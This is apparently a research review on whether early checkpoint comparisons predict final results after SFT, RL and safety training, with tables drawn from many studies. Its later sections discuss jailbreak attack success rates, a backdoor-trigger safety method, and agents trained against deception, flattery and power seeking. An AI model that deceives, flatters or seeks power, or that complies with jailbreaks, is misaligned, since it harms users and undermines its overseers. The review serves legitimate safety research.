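A precisely measured score can still mislead if another stage of training follows. Developers of reasoning models usually run SFT before RL, so the end of SFT is an early checkpoint of the whole process. Separate teams often run the two stages, and the SFT team normally hands over the model with the best score. That model is the right choice only if RL keeps the models in the same order.

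RL can change the ranking of methods after SFT because the model has to find correct answers itself. How much a model gains from RL can therefore depend on a property that hardly affects its SFT score, such as how many hard problems it occasionally solves.

### Better after SFT, worse after RL

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT and then RL with GRPO, using over a million GPU-hours. They started from Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B. The main score was average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. For each SFT recipe, they ran RL at least four times, scored at least four checkpoints, and reported the best result. One RL run took up to five days on eight A100s, or 960 GPU-hours.

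The experimenters varied SFT in two ways. In one scenario, they drew all the examples from the same dataset and changed how many the model saw and how often it repeated them. In the other, every model made one pass through its data, but some trained on the shortest solutions, some on the longest, and others on random samples or mixtures. Both scenarios compare versions of SFT followed by the same RL.

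Heavy repetition improved the SFT score but hurt the final result. Mistral NeMo scored higher after eight passes through its examples than after two, but it ended visibly lower after RL, despite four times as much SFT. On 500 problems from MATH, Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower after SFT than models trained on repeated ones, but 5.94% higher after RL. Mild repetition usually helped both before and after RL, with two passes through half of the examples beating one pass through all of them for the same amount of SFT.

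Models trained on short solutions also improved faster during SFT than models trained on random samples, but scored significantly lower after RL. They improved faster during SFT because short solutions resemble what the model already writes.

In the most extreme case, Qwen3, SFT raised the score substantially, but the final result was often the same as or worse than that of RL without SFT. In one set of tests, only the longest solutions and one mixture of long and short ones improved the final result.

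### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues tested two other ways to choose a model before RL. One uses the loss on held-out example solutions. When a model trains on the same examples too many times, this loss rises even while the benchmark score improves, and the models with higher losses gained less from RL.

The other is Pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves, so Pass@64 indicates how many problems GRPO can learn from. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has the better ordinary score, 50% against 30%, but no problems left to learn from. The second has a Pass@64 of almost 100% and could overtake the first during RL.

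To estimate Pass@k for one problem, they sampled n answers, counted the number correct, c, and calculated the chance that a random k of them include a correct one:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 4 of 256 answers are correct, the ordinary score for the problem is 1.6%, but Pass@64 is 69%.

The table gives Spearman's correlation between the ranking predicted before RL and the actual ranking after it.

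| What varied in SFT | Starting model | SFT models | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition | Llama 3 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount and repetition | Mistral NeMo | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 | 17 | 0.69 | Not used | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo | 12 | 0.70 | Not used | 0.98 |

The SFT score was a useful predictor, but Pass@64 was better in all four comparisons. Held-out loss predicted well when the data came from one source. It was not used to compare datasets because each dataset had its own held-out examples, which made the losses not comparable.

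The size of the improvement is uncertain. With 16 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.95 has one of roughly 0.85 to 0.98. The third row averages correlations from three levels of SFT compute, each of which probably covers only about six models. The table also leaves out Qwen3, where the SFT score was least informative, because its results after RL were too similar to rank. All the experiments used mathematics and GRPO.

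Held-out loss predicted results poorly in the DPO experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, but those experiments compared learning rates and values of β. The models here differed mainly in how much their training data was repeated, and repetition causes the kind of overfitting that held-out loss detects.

SFT can make RL possible even if the score after SFT is a poor predictor of the score after RL. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports no statistically significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO, but every form of SFT it tested beat RL alone. SFT on eight examples with the right form but corrupted reasoning raised final accuracy from 35.00% to 69.30%.

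### Room left for RL

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the final ceiling into two parts:

ceiling after RL = score after SFT + room for RL to improve it

They estimated the ceiling with an S-shaped curve like the one used for ScaleRL. Their main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The table shows how much SFT it took to reach nearly the same score with each of three datasets. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the last column averages the checkpoints trained on each dataset.

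| SFT examples | SFT compute, exaFLOPs | Score after SFT | Average room for RL, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 74.1 | 4.9 |
| 102,000 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 3.6 |
| 889,000 | 174.6 | 74.1 | 7.3 |

A team that compared these three checkpoints would see a tie and probably prefer the smallest dataset because it needed the least compute. If each checkpoint had its dataset's average room for improvement, the ceilings would be about 79, 78 and 81. More SFT on the largest dataset raised the ceiling further, from 80.7 when RL started after 69.8 exaFLOPs of SFT to 84.0 when it started after 698.4.

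More SFT helped until the model overfitted. Ding and colleagues recommend starting RL when the held-out loss is within 2% of its minimum. When they continued SFT on a dataset of easy problems until this loss was at least 10% above its minimum, RL could then improve the model far less. Kang and colleagues similarly found that heavy repetition was harmful.

Unlike them, Ding and colleagues used held-out loss to compare datasets. They could do so because they measured it on a separate set of 199 solutions and their training data came from similar sources. The correlation between a dataset's lowest held-out loss and the ceiling was -0.92. These ceilings are extrapolations, but a check on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which instead used the best score observed within 200 RL steps, gave -0.96.

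The Llama result is less impressive than it looks because the five datasets' scores were already far apart before RL. They ranged from 24.2 to 67.7 after SFT, and RL added less than three points to any of them, so it could hardly change their order. The SFT scores also ranked the datasets exactly as the held-out losses did.

The ranking of different methods also reversed during training in the Qwen experiments, which few other fine-tuning studies show. Within the first 25 exaFLOPs, GRPO and three other methods that used RL reached about 71.5 points, ahead of SFT at 69.8. They then levelled off, and the best of them had an estimated ceiling of 74.3. SFT continued to 76.9, and adding RL after it raised the score to 78.1. An early comparison would have favoured RL alone. However, the methods used different data. SFT trained on 889,000 solutions, while the RL methods used 37,000 problems because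 larger sets had not worked well for them.

### Benefits that appear a stage later

Models can also score almost the same after one stage and differ substantially after the next. Feng and colleagues, who found that the order of interventions was stable within the last stage, tested this on models with 135 million parameters. They included anywhere from none to all of a set of music texts in pretraining, then trained every model on those texts until its loss stopped improving. At that point, the share used in pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music.

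Later fine-tuning on chemistry texts made the models forget some of what they had learned about music. The more music a model had seen in pretraining, the less it forgot. The pattern held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

In that experiment, models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total. A second experiment removed this advantage by giving every model exactly one pass through the music texts, split in different proportions between pretraining and the second stage. Models that saw all of the texts in the second stage had the lowest loss on music right after it. But after the chemistry stage, models that had seen some of the texts in pretraining had lower loss on music. Choosing by the score after the second stage would therefore have picked a recipe that retained less.

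Both experiments measure loss on the earlier subject rather than skill at the new one. They are most relevant to developers whose users will fine-tune the model again and who want it to keep its existing abilities.

### When pretraining loss is a good guide

Some early signals carry over to later stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked chess models through pretraining, SFT and RL. In pretraining, the models learned to predict moves in human games. SFT then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and RL rewarded them only for solving a whole puzzle correctly. Shen, Li and colleagues ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

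Most of the RL runs ended well before levelling off, so the data could not determine their ceilings. The experimenters instead fitted a straight line to each run:

R = R_ref + B (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

For a given amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss had a higher fitted share of puzzles solved. The Spearman correlation between pretraining loss and this share rose in absolute value from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Ceilings on the share could be fitted only for the 20-million-parameter model, and pretraining loss predicted those well too.

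Pretraining loss predicted the score after extensive RL better than it predicted the score after SFT. A model that scores poorly after SFT may therefore still be worth keeping as a candidate for RL if its pretraining loss is low.

The slope B also increased with the amount of pretraining, so the models that started ahead tended to improve faster. In the simple model, this makes r, the correlation between early scores and later gains, positive. If early scores and later gains vary equally, the correlation between early and final scores rises from 0.71 when r is 0 to 0.89 when r is 0.6. The candidates also covered a very wide range of pretraining compute, which makes any ranking easier to predict.

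Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. They compared 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, and decayed the learning rate separately for each one before SFT and RL. All the checkpoints used the same pretraining recipe, so the result doesn't show that pretraining loss can rank different recipes.

### Why perplexity can reverse the order

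Perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, can be a very poor predictor of fine-tuning results when the pre-training recipes differ. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) created 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by changing its training objective, the mix of texts, or how they filtered and labelled the texts. They fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and checked whether signals available before fine-tuning ranked each of the 1,225 pairs of variants correctly. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked in the wrong order.

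| Signal before SFT | Common sense | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, predicting the next token | 67 | 62 | 65 |
| Perplexity, filling gaps in a text | 30 | 38 | 39 |
| Score on document questions, with five examples in the prompt | 30 | 23 | 30 |
| Trained classifier combining five signals | 25 | 27 | 25 |

Ordinary perplexity ranked 67% of pairs of variants in the wrong order, which is worse than chance. This corresponds to a Kendall's correlation of -0.34, so the ranking was partly reversed. This is probably because some variants had learned to predict the next token and others to fill gaps. Ordinary perplexity measures only next-token prediction, so it favours the first group, although practice at filling gaps can help with later fine-tuning.

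Even the classifier that Zeng and colleagues trained on other variants with known results after SFT misordered about a quarter of pairs. It was right about 90% of the time for the pairs furthest apart after SFT but close to chance for the closest pairs. It was more useful for making a shortlist, since its top seven or eight predictions included the eventual best model on every task.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, reach a more favourable conclusion about perplexity. They gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks before scoring them. A base model's perplexity before this fine-tuning predicted its performance afterwards. The fine-tuning also made the model rankings largely agree across benchmarks, whereas they had been inconsistent without it.

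The two findings are compatible because the 61 models probably cover a much wider range of ability than the 50 variants of one size, and Zeng and colleagues deliberately included training objectives that perplexity does not measure equally well. Perplexity is therefore more reliable for comparing models with the same objective and clearly different amounts of training than for choosing between new recipes at a fixed size.

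Fine-tuning every model in the same way before ranking is also a small trial of the next stage. It reduces the advantage of models whose earlier training covered the format of a test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses RL and needs no example answers. It made the model rankings on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA agree much more closely. But agreement between benchmarks after a little training doesn't prove that the same order would hold after a long RL run.

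### When to try the next stage

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues for judging a checkpoint by its potential for further training as well as its current accuracy. Starting the next stage from several candidate checkpoints measures that potential directly. Whether this is worth the compute depends mainly on how much the candidates' current accuracies differ and how differently they are likely to improve.

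A trial RL run would have been unnecessary for the five Llama datasets that Ding and colleagues compared, since their scores were up to 43 points apart and RL added less than three. It would have been useful for their three Qwen checkpoints, which scored within half a point of one another but came from datasets whose average room for improvement through RL differed by up to 3.7 points. A trial is also worthwhile when candidates differ in repetition, solution length or training objective, because ranking such candidates by their current scores has led to mistakes.

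Pass@64 and held-out loss take less compute than RL, so a team can use them to shortlist SFT models before running RL. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding models that have both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another candidate, then ranking the rest by Pass@64. Suppose a team has ten SFT models and a full RL run takes 960 GPU-hours. Running RL on all ten would take 9,600 GPU-hours. If the team instead shortlists three, runs RL on each for a fifth of the full run and continues only the best, the total is 1,344 GPU-hours before evaluation, 40% more than running RL only on the model with the best SFT score.

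The trial is itself an early comparison, and Kang and colleagues warn that the model with the fastest initial gains may not finish best. The team should therefore extend the trial for any candidate whose gains are still growing.

A few complete RL runs can be more useful when a team has many similar SFT models. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of five Llama models and used it to predict the other eleven. Predictions from held-out loss had an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.57 for predictions from the SFT score. For Mistral NeMo, five runs were half of the pool, and accuracy depended heavily on which five they chose.

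If the next stage is short, the team can run all of it. Feng and colleagues used about 10 billion tokens for pretraining and 200 million for the final fine-tuning, so testing a pretrained model on one such fine-tuning task would add only about 2% to the training tokens. A developer who doesn't know what users will train the model on would need to try several tasks, but five would add only about 10%.

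## What do we know about early comparisons of safety training methods?

No published study appears to have measured how well early rankings of safety training methods agree with final ones. The closest evidence comes from papers that, for other reasons, scored several methods at more than one checkpoint. Readers can work out the rankings from those scores, but the tests are small or the checkpoints are far apart.

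Safety training can have two aims, and early comparisons can mislead in a different way for each. Some methods add safe behaviour to a model that lacks it. Their scores start low, so a late-improving method may look useless at first. Other methods protect existing safety while the model trains on something else, such as mathematics. These methods all start from the same safety score, and a comparison measures how quickly it declines. An early comparison may fail to distinguish a method that prevents the decline from one that only delays it.

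### Training a safer household agent

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a ranking of methods that changed during training. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter image-and-text model to carry out household tasks in a simulator without creating hazards, such as leaving a stove on. Before training, the model completed 21 of 32 test tasks, but only one of them safely.

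The training data consisted of pairs of actions. When the agent did something unsafe, another model identified the step responsible and gave feedback. The simulator then returned to that step and the agent tried again. The unsafe action and its safer replacement formed a pair with the same history.

Lee and colleagues compared SFT on the safer actions, DPO on the pairs, and a short round of SFT followed by DPO. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed safely.

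| Training step | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 28.1 |
| 50 | Not reported | 18.8 | 16.1 |
| 70 | Not reported | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 90 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Last reported | 15.6 (step 90) | 18.8 (step 210) | 3.4 (step 150) |

The ranking of methods at step 90 is the reverse of the ranking at step 30, so the Spearman correlation between them is -1. A team that dropped the weakest method at step 30 would have dropped DPO, which ranked first at step 90.

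One task is worth about three points, so some of these changes mean little, such as DPO's one-task dip at step 70. Each method was also run with only one seed, and randomly reordering three methods would reverse their ranking one time in six. The changes within two of the runs are harder to attribute to chance. DPO went from one safe completion at step 30 to eight at step 90, while the combined method went from nine to about three. Even so, runs with other seeds might have peaked at different steps.

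The safe completion rate can fall because an agent completes fewer tasks or because a smaller share of its completions are safe, and the rate alone does not show which has happened. At step 60, the SFT agent completed only 9.4% of the tasks, all of them safely, so its rate was low because it had lost ability. The combined method's agent completed 63% of the tasks at step 90, slightly more than at step 30, but the safe share of its completions had fallen from 47% to 16%.

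The ranking also depends on which checkpoint counts as final. Lee and colleagues score each method by its best checkpoint, which puts the combined method first, DPO second and SFT third. At the last reported checkpoint, the combined method ranks last. They chose the best checkpoints using the same 32 tasks on which they reported results, and first and second place differ by one task. On two larger sets of altered tasks, the combined method's chosen checkpoint beat SFT's by 0.8 and 3.5 points.

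### Protection that fades

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the most useful scores for protective methods in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful answers, school mathematics or database code. They measured attack success, the share of malicious requests that a model fails to refuse, before training and after 5, 10 and 20 epochs.

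They compared plain SFT with four methods that also train on safety examples. SafeTune mixes those examples into the user's data, and Lisa alternates between the two datasets every few steps. BackdoorAlign attaches a secret trigger to the safety examples, and the developer later adds the same trigger to users' requests. DeepAlign limits how much training changes the first few tokens of an answer. The table gives attack success in percent for two of the models after training on harmful answers.

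| Method | Llama, 5 epochs | Llama, 20 epochs | Mistral, 5 epochs | Mistral, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 95.5 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| SafeTune | 25.4 | 64.7 | 32.1 | 70.2 |
| Lisa | 12.0 | 55.8 | 18.5 | 48.4 |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0 | 46.3 | 15.8 | 43.2 |
| DeepAlign | 4.6 | 26.4 | 10.5 | 29.8 |

The five methods ranked in the same order after 5 epochs as after 20, both here and in the other seven combinations of model and dataset. This is the best available evidence that an early ranking of safety methods can hold. It is weaker than the same number of independent results would be, because every combination tests the same five methods. The first comparison also comes a quarter of the way through training, so we don't know whether earlier rankings would hold.

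The ranking held, but the best of the five methods did not stay safe. DeepAlign let through 4.6% of attacks on the Llama model after 5 epochs, 10.8% after 10 and 26.4% after 20. A team that tolerated 5% would have accepted it after 5 epochs and rejected it after 10. An early comparison can therefore pick the best method without showing that it will be good enough later.

Longer training did not change the order of the methods, but changing the data did. BackdoorAlign beat Lisa in all nine combinations, but when Zhang and colleagues trained the Llama model on mathematics and harmful answers together for 5 epochs, 12.6% of attacks succeeded against Lisa and 19.5% against BackdoorAlign.

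Zhang and colleagues also propose their own method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each step, it calculates one weight update for the user's task and another that would make the model better at refusing a sample harmful request. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task update. In the plots they describe, SPF's advantage widens over the epochs as protection from the other methods fades.

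On the Mistral model, SPF probably rose from fourth of six methods to first as training on harmful answers continued. After 5 epochs, its attack success rate was 24.0%, which would put it behind DeepAlign, BackdoorAlign and Lisa. By 20 epochs, the lowest rate among those three was 29.8%. SPF would have finished first even if its rate had not changed, and Zhang and colleagues report that it got safer with more training. If so, a team that kept only the best three methods after 5 epochs would have dropped the one that later ranked first.

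This crossing is likely but not certain, because the scores for SPF and its rivals come from separate tables whose figures don't always match. For the same Qwen model, attack success after plain SFT on code is 21.8% in one table and 27.0% in another. The paper also describes SPF's attack success as quickly approaching zero on every dataset, which is hard to reconcile with 24.0% after 5 epochs.

If the crossing is real, it fits the idea that early rankings hold when score curves have similar shapes. Four of the methods use extra safety examples, and all four lose protection gradually. SPF changes the updates instead, and only SPF appears to have moved in the ranking.

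### Damage that partly repairs itself

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe at first and safer later. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with LoRA on each of five harmless datasets. After each of five epochs, they gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and counted the harmful answers using Llama Guard, an automated judge.

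The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. In both 8-billion-parameter models, it ended close to its starting level. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ended safer than it began, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became more harmful on average.

A comparison of protective methods after one or two epochs could therefore overstate their benefit, because some of the damage they prevent might have disappeared anyway. This is a guess, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't show how a protective method's advantage changed from epoch to epoch.

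The result from Vishnubhotla and colleagues seems to conflict with the steady decline in safety that Zhang and colleagues found. Both groups fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same school mathematics problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, attack success rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after 5 epochs and 14.5% after 20. They took no scores between the start and epoch 5, so they would have missed an early peak. Vishnubhotla and colleagues would have missed a later rise because they stopped at 5 epochs. The groups also used different requests and judges.

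The judge's mistakes can change a model's harmfulness rate even when its safety has not changed. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions often answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of those answers as harmful. After this training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. SafeLoRA, a protective variant of LoRA, brought the rate down to 4.5%, but part of that drop may come from the judge's mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores because high perplexity can reveal incoherent answers.

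Two safety measures can rank the first and last checkpoints of the same run in opposite orders. When the smallest Llama model was trained on general instructions, its harmfulness rate was lower after the fifth and final epoch than after the first, but a second judge found that it complied with more of the unsafe requests.

### Half an hour per method

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a large project in which AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 chose safety training methods almost entirely from short runs. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), invented facts and privacy violations.

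For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the result and added it to a shared leaderboard. Across all runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

Short runs made this search practical. Training 1,601 methods takes about 800 GPU-hours at half an hour each, but would take about 8,000 at five hours each. Short runs also favour methods that work quickly, and this bias can grow over time. Agents read the leaderboard and extend the code of high-scoring methods, so they are less likely to build improved versions of methods that start slowly.

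The agents' proposals for each problem were also very similar. For flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. If an unusual method needed more than 30 minutes before its benefits appeared, few similar methods were available to replace it. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from SFT to preference optimisation when it scored better, but those scores also came from short runs.

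### A score that can stay at zero

The scoring rule adds another difficulty for methods that improve unevenly. Each problem had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimise. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

g = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap, so g is 0.25. The overall score is the geometric mean of the gains on n benchmarks:

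G = (g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ)^(1/n)

If any benchmark remains at or below its baseline, G is zero. The next table compares two invented methods on three benchmarks.

| Method | Gains on the three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, after a short run | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| B, with slightly more training | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
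| B, later still | 0.50, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

After the short run, B has the same overall score as a method that did nothing, and A ranks above B. B needs to close only 1% of the gap on the third benchmark to move ahead of A. B made most of its progress before the comparison, but the scoring rule makes it look like a method that improves late.

Chance can have the same effect. Suppose the third benchmark has 300 questions, baseline accuracy is 50%, and B truly raises it to 51.5%. About 30% of the time, the measured accuracy will be no higher than the baseline, and B will get an overall score of zero. With an exact measurement, B would score about 0.20.

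The rule is useful because it stops an agent from winning with a large gain on one benchmark that leaves the others unchanged. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. The evaluator also returns the gain on each benchmark, so an agent can see what held a method back and revise it, but the leaderboard ranks methods by the overall score. If a method has improved on all but one benchmark, training it for longer would allow time in which the last one could improve, without weakening the rule for the final choice.

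Zeros also complicate the comparison with human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check for lost general ability. A zero doesn't show that an idea had no effect, because it could mean that the idea failed that check or that one benchmark had not improved.

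### Tests of the winning methods

Chen and colleagues tested the leading methods in three further ways. On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten problems. For the other two tests, they used the leading method that scored best on that benchmark. Its gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It also improved behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of one, three or five turns.

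These tests change the questions, the model size and the form of the evaluation, but none of those in the main text gives the methods more training time. They are good evidence that the winners have real effects beyond the benchmarks used for selection. However, they compare each winner with an untrained model, not with the methods it beat, so all three tests would give the same results even if a rejected method would have done better after five hours of training.

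A separate experiment came closer to normal production training. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. They tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached 65% on the Petri audit, using about 2,400 examples. The released model, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. The experiment doesn't show whether more training with the winning data would close the gap, or whether another solution would have closed more of it.

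Chen and colleagues say that some serious failures may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. They call for research on "which cheap short-horizon measures can reliably predict expensive long-horizon outcomes", and on forecasting whether a method will work before anyone runs it. Their concern is partly about long evaluations rather than long training, but the same question applies to early rankings. They also note that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks.

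The project already has most of what it needs for a first test. Each problem produced roughly 150 scored methods, each trained for half an hour, for a total of about 75 GPU-hours. Retraining ten of them for five hours each would take another 50 GPU-hours. If the ten included the leaders, some middling methods and a few that improved every benchmark but one, comparing their half-hour and five-hour rankings would give a first estimate of how often half an hour is enough.

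### A winner that didn't transfer

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, shows another way a small-scale result can mislead. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0 means no improvement over the weak model and 1 means matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine agents then reached 0.97 in another five.

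The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, calls this the agents' most effective method. But according to the technical account, this method had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the trial apparently did not test the one that reached 0.97.

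This disappointing trial shows that a method's success can depend on the model and data, whatever the length of training. It is not evidence of late improvement, because the original fine-tuning runs were complete, each taking less than two hours, and the trial used a different model, data and infrastructure. The method relies on the strong model's own preferences between answers to correct the weak labels. Wen and colleagues report that those preferences were too weak on the production data, possibly because their way of eliciting them was too simple. They also tried only one method, so the trial can't show whether a lower-ranked method would have overtaken it.

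Wen and colleagues point out that a search guided only by scores might abandon a whole approach after one bad result. An agent that reads the training logs might find that the updates had become unstable, correct the settings and get a strong result. When a method has a low early score, checking why can be more useful than measuring it again.

### Two kinds of mistake

Misranking safety methods can lead a developer to drop a method that would have become safer, or to adopt one whose safety fades. The first mistake normally stays hidden, because testing the released model doesn't show how the dropped method would have performed. In the household experiment, a team that stopped DPO at step 30 would have recorded one safe completion in 32 and had no reason to suspect that longer training could produce eight. Among protective methods, SPF on the Mistral model is the probable example of one that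 could be wrongly dropped.

A team can discover the second mistake by testing the model again at the end of training, but the remedy depends on why the team was training the model. If the aim is to add safety, the team can go back to a better checkpoint. For example, the combined method's agent performed best at step 30, so a team that had saved those weights could return to them after training to step 150.

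Returning to an earlier checkpoint is harder when safety has to last through training on another task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the last epoch generally gave the best accuracy on the task, so developers have a reason to continue even if safety is declining. With DeepAlign on the Llama model, returning from 20 epochs to 5 would cut attack success from 26.4% to 4.6% but give up 15 epochs of training on the task. A developer that lets customers fine-tune the model may not control when training stops.

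The second mistake can do more direct damage, since an unsafe model may reach users if nobody repeats the test. A team comparing protective methods should score them at the longest training length it expects, even if it can do this only for the finalists. When that is impossible, two early scores are much better than one. For example, attack success against DeepAlign on the Llama model more than doubled between 5 and 10 epochs, a warning sign that was not visible from DeepAlign's lead over the other methods.
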